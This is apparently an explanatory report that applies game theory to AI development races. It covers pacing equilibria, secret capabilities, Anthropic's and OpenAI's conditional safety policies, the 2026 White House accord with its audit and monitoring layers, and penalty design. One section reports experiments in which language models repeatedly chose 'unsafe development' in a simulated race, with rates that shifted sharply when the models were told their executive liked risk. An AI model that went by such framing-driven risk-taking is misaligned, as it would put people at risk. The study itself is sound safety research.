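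If the hazard is the same at every point above the threshold, two cutoffs determine which patterns can be equilibria:

1. Racing together instead of pacing together makes each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below this amount, the extra growth is worth the danger. Either firm would abandon joint pacing, and only racing is an equilibrium.
2. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress continues to eat into its profits. If the hazard is below this larger amount, racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races.
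3. Between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
4. Above the larger amount, a leader gains by pausing briefly even if its rival never slows down, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Only pacing remains.

When danger rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant hazard and compare that with the same cutoffs.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The equivalent hazard is 0.9. For two firms level at the threshold, joint pacing is worth 0.4 to each per unit of its current profit flow and joint racing about 0.345, so both would prefer to pace together. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival always races, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again, compared with 0.3448 by racing from the start. Slowing down lowers its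 payoff by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough for it to refuse, which is the assurance problem in a richer setting.

Whether the firms hold back also depends on where they start. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9, the other values are the same and the firms are tied. The model's formulas imply that they will wait for safety only if they are no more than about 0.06 units of capability above the threshold. Safety covers that distance in about an eighth of the time a firm takes to gain one unit at full speed. If they are further above the threshold, they prefer to race on, because waiting means a long period of danger without profit growth. An industry that has already moved far beyond what safety researchers can handle may therefore be unable to pace itself, even though it could have done so earlier.

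### Why better safety research may not end the race

Faster safety progress (a higher g) favours pacing. It lets firms develop more quickly without passing the threshold, and racing adds less to their profits. But it also makes racing safer, because the leader pulls away from the threshold more slowly. The first effect is at least as strong as the second, so a higher g never shrinks the range of conditions that supports pacing or widens the range that supports racing.

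Racing can still be an equilibrium. Suppose the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. With α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas allow permanent racing if each extra unit of distance adds no more than about 7.5 to the hazard when safety moves at half of full speed. As safety approaches full speed, that limit falls only to 4. If each unit adds less than 4, two firms that expect each other to race will do so however fast safety improves. Research can therefore make restraint more attractive without giving either firm reason to expect it from the other.

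More patient firms also find pacing easier if danger grows as a race goes on, because they give more weight to the later stages. If the danger is constant, patience does not change the cutoffs.

Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can pace permanently by agreeing that if either stops pacing, both will race forever. When the hazard stays below the larger cutoff, this agreement works if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every point. The threat is credible because neither firm wants to stop alone once the race has started. In this model, unlike in the short race of Han and colleagues, a rival sees any acceleration at once and can respond before a lead has opened.

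### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

Rivals can't respond immediately if a firm can develop a system privately. To model this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a system and deploying it. Rivals see the new capability only at deployment, which is also when it starts to earn profits and create danger.

A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains on its rival at the rate 1 − g. The rival notices after a lag L, when the firm leads by (1 − g)L. If the rival then races at the same speed, the firm keeps its lead and continues to earn extra profits until a disaster strikes. A longer lag therefore makes secret racing more profitable.

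With a constant hazard, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3, the model gives these limits. A lag of 1 is the time a firm needs to gain one unit of capability at full speed.

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibria if capabilities are visible | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing only | Pacing is impossible |
| 0.6 | Racing and pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | Racing and pacing | 0.20 |
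| 0.9 | Racing and pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Pacing only | Any lag |

Secrecy does the most harm when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing, because even a short head start can then tempt them. At a hazard of 0.6, they can tolerate less than a sixth of the lag they can at 0.9. In the version with a lag, mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium, however high the hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator from outside the company who follows its research. They name METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, as a possible evaluator. In their model, the benefit comes from rivals finding out sooner, so an evaluator that reported only to the company's own board would not provide it.

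The model cannot be used to estimate how long a lag real developers could tolerate. Its numbers are illustrative, it assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, and it includes only two firms. If there were a third, the other two would also need to be able to see what it was doing.

### When developers disagree about the danger

So far both developers have had the same estimate of the risk. Suppose instead that, with the values of 10, −10 and −90, developer A puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent and B puts it at 20 percent. Racing is dominant for A, and B knows it. B estimates that racing is worth −18 and restraining alone −26, so it races too, although it considers the race four times as dangerous as A does. Both developers also raced when only one had a temptation of 8. The same thing happens in Fudenberg and Koh's model if one firm believes that the hazard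 is below the smaller cutoff, because that firm expects to do better by racing than by joint pacing, whatever its rival does.

Askell and colleagues write that the more cautious company expects a less worried rival to exploit its restraint and expects more harm if that rival gets ahead. Both expectations make restraint less attractive.

Doubt about a rival's estimate can be enough to start a race, even between two worried developers. Suppose that among many developers, 40 percent put the chance of disaster at 5 percent, 30 percent put it at 15, and 30 percent put it at 20. Two of them meet, and neither knows the other's estimate. The least worried developers always race. A developer in the middle group will hold back only if it is at least 63 percent sure that its rival will too. It can be at most 60 percent sure, because 40 percent of developers always race, so it races. A developer in the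 most worried group needs to be only 44 percent sure, but with both other groups racing, it can be at most 30 percent sure. Everyone therefore races, although 60 percent would have held back if they had been sure that their rival would too.

If the least worried group were 35 percent of developers instead of 40, the other 65 percent could all hold back, provided they expected one another to. A small change in how many developers dismiss the danger can therefore determine what the rest do.

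When developers disagree about the danger, the assurance account holds only if every developer that could spoil restraint thinks the danger exceeds its own threshold, and the others know this. Evidence can help. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting the belief that safety risks can be ignored and making it widely known that developers share the same concerns. In the example above, two worried developers could both hold back if each could prove its estimate to the other.

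It is difficult for a developer to prove that it would hold back if its rivals did, because a developer that intends to race also gains when its rival holds back. In the assurance game with payoffs 6, 5, 3 and 0, a racer gets 5 against a restrained rival and 3 against another racer. A developer therefore has a reason to call for restraint and exaggerate its fears even if it plans to race. A statement of concern is better evidence when the developer also does something that would put a secret racer at a disadvantage, such as letting rivals see what it has built before release.

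## What developers' conduct and experiments show about their payoffs

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written into their policies that they will hold back only if their rivals do. These policies show that they expect to lose by restraining alone, as a player would in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. The two games differ in whether a player would hold back if all its rivals did, and it is harder to tell what either company would do in that case.

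### Policies that depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. That commitment, as quoted, included no exception for what rivals might do.

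Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives "a collective action problem" as the reason. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

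The new policy has two lists of precautions. Anthropic expects to carry out the first list whatever its rivals do. This list includes a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and protections at least as strong as the existing ones against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The second list is more ambitious and is meant for the whole industry. For example, it calls for the most advanced systems to have security good enough that even well-resourced attackers would probably fail to steal a model. Anthropic says of these precautions that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it has made separate commitments for situations "where we can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

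This is how a developer in an assurance game would behave. Restraint may be less burdensome when everyone accepts it. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers in a credible industry-wide safety regime would have to guard their models only against outsiders, not against one another.

OpenAI has a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks from its models. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts it, if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to do four things:

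1. Confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed.
2. Acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment.
3. Assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI updated the framework, Fortune (2025) reported. One weakness is that several developers could use the same clause at once. Suppose three developers keep their safeguards at 10 on some scale, and a fourth releases a dangerous system with safeguards at 4. Each of the three could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the fourth. Each could argue that its change adds little risk, because a dangerous system is already on the market. But together the three changes might add a lot of risk, and one careless developer could lower safeguards across the industry almost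 to its own level.

The clause also takes effect only after a rival releases a dangerous system, so a rival that trained one in secret might have a lead by then. This delay weakens the clause as a threat of retaliation, as the lag does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Neither policy proves that its author is in an assurance game. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also like to promise restraint on condition that others restrain. The promise might persuade a rival to slow down, and the developer would not have to keep it if any competitor kept racing. The two games differ in whether the developer would prefer to race once its rivals had actually slowed down, that is, whether T is greater than R. The policies give little evidence about this, though they are informative about S, the payoff from restraining alone.

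Laws can limit the clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival behaves badly. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach, including internal practices that go beyond current law. OpenAI could use such a clause to relax those extra practices, but the clause cannot excuse it from a legal duty.

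### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics and supporters of Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) disagree about what the company had promised. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as a set of capability levels with matching precautions and a commitment to pause. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much.

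Someone who had pushed for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They explained that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But they conceded that readers could easily have believed Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. Commenting on the same post on the website LessWrong, a critic replied that if the promise had always been conditional, Anthropic could have written it that way.

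Both sides could be right about the text. A promise with an escape clause is conditional in law and logic, but rivals and the public may still rely on it as if it were firm. The question for the game is whether breaking the promise would have harmed Anthropic more than keeping it. The company evidently thought it would not, or at least that it might not in future. It accepted its critics' anger before any rival had put it in the position it feared.

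A company can also drop a promise that has no such clause. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford gives the example of Google, which pledged in 2018, after employee protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the commitment in 2025 and cited competition as one of its reasons.

Smaller revisions can matter too. Anthropic revised its new policy four times in under five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the same reasoning about rivals, but by then the company had changed its test for when AI has automated AI research. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, the test was met if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or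 if progress doubled compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. Whether the new test is stricter or looser depends on how fast AI was already improving. There may be good scientific reasons for the change, but under a voluntary policy the company writes the test it has to pass.

### The pauses and appeals of 2026

Developers also held back in practice in 2026. OpenAI paused training and shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused some of its work. These decisions are better evidence than a policy document because pausing hurts the developer. It delays products, leaves expensive computing power with less useful work to do and gives rivals time to catch up.

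A developer that pauses while its rivals carry on need not contradict either game. In both, S is lower than P, so a developer that expects its rivals to race should race too, but the games compare long-term policies. A short pause can be worthwhile by itself, even for a company that is otherwise racing, if it prevents an accident that would bring lawsuits, drive customers away or have worse consequences.

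In the baseline of Gan's model, a lab that delays by a month on its own loses 2.75 percent of its expected value. It would still pause if the month lowered the industry's cumulative hazard by more than 0.0275, which is roughly a 2.75 percentage point cut in the chance of catastrophe when that chance is small. A lab that found a serious fault in its newest system might easily be in that position. The same is true of a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the danger is high.

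OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in the same year, but each may have been dealing with problems in its own systems, so self-interest could explain the pauses even if no rival matched them. If a company kept holding back after solving its own problems, and sped up only when a rival did, that would be much stronger evidence of an assurance game. If it sped up as soon as its rivals slowed down, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma.

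A developer gives up less by making a public appeal than by pausing. The leaders of three rival companies supported Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", so they matched him at least in words. But a developer gains in either game when the others slow down, and it can endorse a general slowdown without committing itself to anything. Gan cites Amodei for the industry's objection that a lab that slows its research may lose its commercial lead to a rival. This objection, too, concerns what a lab loses by restraining itself alone.

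The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" is a different kind of evidence, since employees do not decide how fast their company moves and may not share its preferences. Such a letter could still change the company's payoffs if managers believed that the people who signed might leave over safety. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so the risk of losing them would make racing less attractive.

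### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to set up four layers of control, which Gan describes as follows:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
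2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They describe themselves as "committed to doing this", but the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It does not limit how fast they develop AI or require them to publish the audit results. The text leaves legislation for later: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

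The accord changes neither the prize for arriving first nor the share of the danger that falls on rivals, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much from speed as before. Audits could still make the race less dangerous by improving safety work. Gan estimates how much this might help by making each month of safety research produce more useful knowledge:

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe if labs kept the same speed | Computing power that racing labs spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe after they speed up |
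|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

As with stricter safety requirements, the labs race faster when the danger falls, which here cancels 26 to 34 percent of the improvement. At double the baseline, the chance of catastrophe falls by 31 percentage points, compared with 43 if the labs had kept to their old speed.

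These figures show what would happen if audits made safety research more productive, but not whether audits would do so. Gan's model also leaves out the work of monitoring and oversight itself. An auditor might find a serious problem that the company had missed, and the board committee might then delay a release, so the accord could slow development even though it sets no speed limit. But the committee could also choose not to delay, and a rival would still gain if it did.

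The accord could also do more in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma. If the signatories used their meetings to share their auditors' findings, each might become more confident that the others were being careful. With the payoffs 6, 5, 3 and 0, being careful becomes a developer's better choice once it is more than 75 percent confident that the others will be careful too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the added confidence would not help, because racing is the better choice whatever the others do. Regular meetings of competitors may also raise antitrust concerns, though Gan notes that US guidance treats joint work on standards differently from agreements on prices or output.

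Wildeford considers voluntary commitments a prisoner's dilemma and expects them to need legal backing eventually, but describes three ways they can still be useful. Companies that break a public promise risk public anger and new regulation, if people are paying attention. Governments can learn from voluntary practice which rules work before making them compulsory, as happened with safety standards in aviation. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do.

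The last of these could give the accord some legal force without any new statute. If five signatories hired outside auditors and the sixth did not, a person harmed by the sixth company's model could use the difference as evidence of carelessness. Breaking the promise could then expose the company to damages, even though nobody could enforce the promise directly. But such a lawsuit comes only after harm, and it does nothing about a company that follows every step of the accord while developing models at full speed.

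Turning the accord into law would make the four layers compulsory. In Gan's model, developers would still race as fast as before, because a law that requires audits does not reduce what they gain from speed.

### An AI race with human players

Company conduct has too many possible explanations to show which payoffs developers face. In an experiment, researchers can set the payoffs and see how people respond. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. The researchers paired participants and asked each to play a company in a technological race.

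In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned a small amount each round:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. A winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

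The four payoffs follow from these rules if each player makes the same choice throughout. Two safe players each earn 9 over nine rounds plus half the prize, for a total of 59. Two unsafe players each get 68 if they avoid a setback. With a maximum risk of p, they each expect 68(1 − p), so they would do better by both playing safe only when p is above about 13 percent. If only one player is unsafe, that player expects 121.6(1 − p) and the safe opponent gets 5.4.

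| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Confidence needed to restrain | Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | No confidence is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3% | 56% |

In the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, racing was the dominant choice and slightly better for both players, so there was no dilemma. The other two groups played an assurance game. A prisoner's dilemma would have required a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 percent, and no group's maximum risk was in that range.

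Unsafe play was more tempting in the actual race than the table suggests, because players could choose again each round. A player who is unsafe once and safe for the other eight rounds beats an always-safe rival by half a step. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player's chance of a setback is only 10 percent, and the expected payoff is about 99 instead of 59. Someone who always plays safe is therefore easy to exploit in all three groups. When Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies, they found that opening with an unsafe move was the equilibrium at 10 and 60 percent. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium was to start safe and then copy the rival's last move.

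People responded to the risk much less than this theory predicts. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han's model predicts that players who strongly favour whichever strategy earns the most will choose unsafe development 99 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent of the time when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. Participants chose it 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent risk groups. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90 percent group would be safer and that people's attitude to risk would affect how often they chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction.

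The 10 percent group raced more than the others, but this comparison is weak. The researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

A rival's last move better predicted what people did. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had played unsafe in the previous round. Players who match their rivals could be treating the race as an assurance game, or retaliating as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some pairs may also have been more reckless than others. When the analysis gives each pair its own starting tendency toward unsafe play, the odds are only about 1.3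 times as high, and the result falls just short of statistical significance.

The finding in the title, that falling behind makes people act less safely, is also less certain than it sounds. After rounds where both players had been safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result is statistically significant only when the analysis also includes each player's first move. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these tests in advance, and they warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect.

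A company's board has far more at stake than £2, and it can take months over a decision, consult lawyers and talk to its rivals. The players also saw each other's choices after every round, while AI developers can hide much of their work. The most important difference may be that only a winner could suffer a setback in the experiment, so it was safest to fall behind. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster hurts every developer, including careful ones. The experiment also had no regulator or fine, so it cannot show how people would respond to a binding rule.

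### The same race with language models

Pham and colleagues gave the same two-player game to seven language models. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of risk. Their average rates of unsafe choices in the first five rounds were much further apart than those of the three human groups:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
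| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Averages like these can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, which is close to the best strategy given the payoffs. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but its choices depended far less on the rival's last move than people's did.

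The models' choices are not good evidence of how their developers would behave. A language model in this game has no investors, customers or computing bills, and its choices depend heavily on how the researchers describe its role. When they told a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, the rate of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, attitude to risk made almost no difference.

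The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested this with another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. A model that can recite the rules may therefore still choose without knowing which option has the higher payoff. The researchers did not give this test to the seven models in the table, which might have done better.

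Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, where theory often predicts more racing as the number of players grows. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time, so neither model's rate rose steadily. The payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players, so these results cannot isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

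## How a penalty changes the game

Players in the race experiments risked a setback, but nobody punished them for racing. Suppose a law now penalizes any developer that races. The expected penalty, e, is the probability that the authorities catch and sanction a racer, multiplied by the racer's total loss from the sanction. A developer that restrains itself faces no penalty, so R and S stay the same, while T falls to T − e and P falls to P − e.

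### Two thresholds

If the other developer restrains, restraint is now the better reply when R > T − e, or equivalently

e > T − R.

If the other developer races, restraint is the better reply when S > P − e, or equivalently

e > P − S.

Restraint is the dominant choice when e exceeds both amounts.

The two amounts reflect different reasons for racing. T − R is what a developer gains by taking advantage of a careful rival, and P − S is the loss it avoids by not being the only careful one. A lawmaker who considers only the gain from cheating may set the penalty too low, because developers also race to protect themselves from one another.

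With R = 6, P = 3, S = 0 and T = 8, a developer gains 2 by exploiting a careful rival and 3 by protecting itself from a careless one.

| Expected penalty, e | Payoff of a lone racer | Payoff of each of two racers | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.25 | 5.75 | 0.75 | Assurance game, racing risk-dominant |
| 2.75 | 5.25 | 0.25 | Assurance game, restraint risk-dominant |
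| 3.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | Restraint dominant |

If the penalty is below 2, a developer still does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the penalty only lowers both developers' payoffs. If it is between 2 and 3, a developer that races alone gets less than the 6 it would get from mutual restraint, but a developer that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the penalty is above 3, a developer does better by showing restraint whatever its rival does.

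Restraint becomes risk-dominant when the penalty e exceeds 2.5, halfway between the two thresholds. This follows from the condition R + S > (T − e) + (P − e), which gives e > (T + P − R − S)/2.

A partial penalty can therefore change the kind of game without changing what anyone does. At e = 2.25, two developers who expect each other to race will keep racing, pay the penalty and end up with 0.75 each. An observer might miss the law's effect, which is that each developer would now stop if it were confident that the other would.

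If both developers obey a law with a penalty above 3, neither is penalized and each gets 6 instead of 3. The legal scholar Richard McAdams (2008), in *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma*, gives this as one reason the game appeals so much to lawyers, who had mentioned it in more than 3,000 law review publications. If a problem is a prisoner's dilemma, a sanction can make everyone better off, so the case for a law is unusually strong. McAdams warns that this tempts scholars to see the game where it doesn't exist.

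### Why an assurance game needs a smaller penalty

When T = 5, the developers are in an assurance game before any law exists, but racing is risk-dominant. An expected penalty above 1 makes restraint risk-dominant instead. When T = 8, the expected penalty must exceed 2.5 to have the same effect.

The same difference appears in how confident a developer must be that its rival will hold back. With a penalty, the required confidence is

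(P − S − e) / (R − T + P − S),

as long as R − T + P − S is positive, as it is in both examples.

| Expected penalty, e | Confidence needed if T = 5 | Confidence needed if T = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | No confidence is enough |
| 1 | 50% | No confidence is enough |
| 2 | 25% | No confidence is enough |
| 2.25 | 19% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 13% | 50% |
| 2.75 | 6% | 25% |
| Above 3 | None | None |

A small fine can thus help a lot in an assurance game but not at all in a prisoner's dilemma. But the penalty that makes restraint dominant is 3 in both columns, because the temptation T does not affect what a developer loses by restraining alone. A regulator that wants developers to show restraint even when they distrust each other needs the same penalty in either game.

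The table also covers developers with different temptations. If A's temptation is 8 and B's is 5, both race without a penalty. At e = 2.25, A will show restraint if it is more than 75 percent sure that B will, and B will show restraint if it is more than 19 percent sure that A will. Most of the benefit to B comes from the penalty on A, which gives B a new reason to expect restraint from A.

### A penalty that leaves one developer racing

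If the first developer to arrive takes nearly the whole market, T may be much higher. If T = 10 and the other payoffs are unchanged, the gain from exploiting a careful rival is now 4, more than the 3 a developer saves by protecting itself.

At an expected penalty of 3.5, the payoffs are:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 6.5 |
| **A races** | 6.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

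If B restrains, A prefers to race and pay the penalty, because 6.5 is more than 6. If B races, A prefers to restrain, because 0 is more than −0.5. The same is true of B. In each equilibrium where neither developer chooses at random, one races and the other restrains. Game theorists call this game Hawk-Dove, or Chicken. It arises whenever the penalty is between 3 and 4.

With this penalty, one developer races instead of two, which may make the world safer. But the developer that obeys the law gets nothing, while the one that breaks it still does better than it would under mutual restraint. The outcome is also unstable if neither developer knows which of them will give way. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each races half the time, so both race a quarter of the time. Only a penalty above 4 makes restraint the dominant strategy.

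### When the chance of being caught is low

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, reprinted from a 1968 essay), the economist Gary Becker separates the size of a punishment from the chance of receiving it. He assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Offenders can therefore have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

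In Becker's notation, p is the probability of conviction, f is what the punishment costs the offender in money, and Y is the income from the offence. An offender expects

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U is the value the offender places on each amount. If the offender cares only about the average result and not about risk, this is worth the same as a certain income of Y − pf. The expected penalty e is then simply p times f, and the sanction needed to reach a given e is e divided by p.

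| Chance that a racer pays | Sanction for restraint to be risk-dominant if T = 5 | Sanction for restraint to be risk-dominant if T = 8 | Sanction for restraint to be dominant in either game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 25% | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 10% | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| 1% | 100 | 250 | 300 |

A sanction just above 3 is enough to deter a developer that is certain to pay it. If the authorities catch only one racer in ten, the sanction must be above 30, which is five times what a developer gets from mutual restraint. A fine may therefore be much larger than the gain from a violation and still be far too small to deter it.

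Becker noticed that a government could halve the chance of conviction and double the punishment, which would leave the expected penalty unchanged and save money on police and courts. If offenders were neutral about risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those extremely harshly. Becker suggests that this saving may explain why English-speaking countries punished so harshly in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when offenders were unlikely to be caught. With fines, the method works only up to the amount the offender can pay.

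A penalty's effect also depends on how offenders feel about risk. Suppose a lone racer with a payoff of 8 faces either a guaranteed loss of 2 or a one-in-four chance of losing everything. Both have an expected penalty of 2, which leaves 6 on average, the same as mutual restraint. A cautious developer that values a payoff by its square root treats the gamble as worth a guaranteed 4.5, so it restrains. A developer that likes risk and values a payoff by its square treats the gamble as worth a guaranteed 6.9 or so, so it races.

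Judges often claim that the certainty of conviction matters more than the severity of punishment. In Becker's theory, this is true only of offenders who like risk. Leaders who have staked a company on winning the race might well like risk, and better detection would then deter their companies more than an equivalent rise in the fine.

The chance of a sanction can also depend on how many developers race. For example, a regulator might have the staff to pursue only one case. With a sanction of 4 and T = 8, a developer that races alone is certain to be sanctioned and ends up with 4, so it would rather restrain. If both race, each has a half chance of being sanctioned and expects 3 − 2 = 1, which is better than the 0 it would get by restraining alone. A sanction large enough to deter a developer from racing alone can therefore leave both racing.

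### Laws that work through expectations

A law can change what developers expect of one another as well as the penalties they face. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, illustrates this with the choice of which side of the road to drive on. If drivers have no custom, a government can create one without threatening anybody by announcing that everyone should drive on the right, because a driver who expects others to keep right will want to do the same.

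The announcement provides what Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to expect one another to choose it. Schelling asked people in New Haven where and when they would meet someone in New York City if they had made no arrangement. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon.

McAdams cites two experiments in which players had to match one another's choices and could do so in three equally good ways. In one, a suggestion from the experimenters raised the rate of successful matching from 40 to 98 percent. In the other, a message from one randomly selected player raised it from 17.8 to 78.9 percent. Neither experiment involved laws, and McAdams says they support his theory only indirectly. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* describes the effect as exceedingly difficult to test in the field.

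In the assurance game with T = 5, a statute with no penalty could be enough to produce restraint if it made each developer more than 75 percent sure that the other would comply. Each developer has to believe that its rival will hold back and that the rival expects it to do the same. A statute's publicity would help with both, because each developer would know that the other had read it. Private bodies can also create focal points, so a well-known industry agreement might have a similar effect.

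The experiments probably make this look easier than it would be for AI developers. Players who followed a misleading message lost no more than players who guessed wrong on their own. But a developer that trusts a law its rival ignores gets 0 instead of the 3 it would have got by racing. A modest penalty reduces this problem. At e = 1, a developer needs to be only 50 percent sure that its rival will comply, so the announcement doesn't need to raise its confidence as much.

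None of this helps when racing is dominant. With T = 8 and no penalty, even if a law convinced A that B would restrain, A would still race, because it would get 8 instead of 6. As McAdams puts it, "Solving cooperation problems requires a change in payoffs", whereas coordination problems require only the right expectations. Once the expected penalty exceeds 2, A does better by restraining if it expects B to restrain, so the law's announcement and its penalty can both encourage restraint.

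In a game of Chicken, an announcement can influence which player gives way. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, had people play such a game after receiving a message that highlighted one of its equilibria. Players tended to end up at that equilibrium even when a visibly random device had selected the message. When T = 10 and the penalty is 3.5, a regulator's public statements could similarly settle which developer races and which gives way, but they could not bring about mutual restraint, because either developer would still gain by racing if the other held back.

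### Sanctions that slow a racer down

In the race model of Han and colleagues, an unsafe developer risks being found out in each round and losing its earnings from that round. In a short race, this simple form of regulation does not change which choice spreads, even if the developer also loses its earnings from all later rounds.

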